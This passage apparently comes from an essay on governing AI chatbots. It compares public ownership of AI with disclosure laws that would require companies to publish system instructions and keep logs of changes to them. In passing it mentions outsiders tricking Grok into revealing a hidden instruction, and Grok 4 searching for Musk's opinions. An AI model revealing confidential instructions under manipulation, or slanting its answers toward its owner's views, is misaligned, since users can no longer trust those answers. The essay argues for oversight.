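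Taxpayers would fund a publicly owned AI system, so it would not need to sell advertising or keep people talking. A board independent of ministers could publish the system's instructions and choose its sources in the open. But a government that captured the board could change the answers everyone received, faster than Argentina's government changed the inflation index. Publishing the model itself would be one safeguard, because universities and other countries could run their own copies and compare the answers. Several public models would be safer than one if they were trained on different sources.

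Disclosure laws would leave AI companies in private hands but make their choices easier to check. Voluntary disclosure is unlikely to be enough. The law review essay notes that platforms readily discuss their content rules but rarely explain how their algorithms hold people's attention unless courts or regulators force them to. A law could require companies to publish a chatbot's standing instructions, keep a tamper-evident log of every change to them, and list the sources the chatbot prefers or excludes. Outsiders would then have found the February 2025 instruction to Grok without tricking the chatbot into revealing it.

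A regulator could let only accredited researchers see the most sensitive parts of the list, to avoid helping propagandists. But the regulator would then decide who counts as a researcher, and might leave out its critics. A disclosure law would also have to protect outsiders' right to test a model, since published instructions don't reveal behavior like Grok 4's searches for Musk's opinions.
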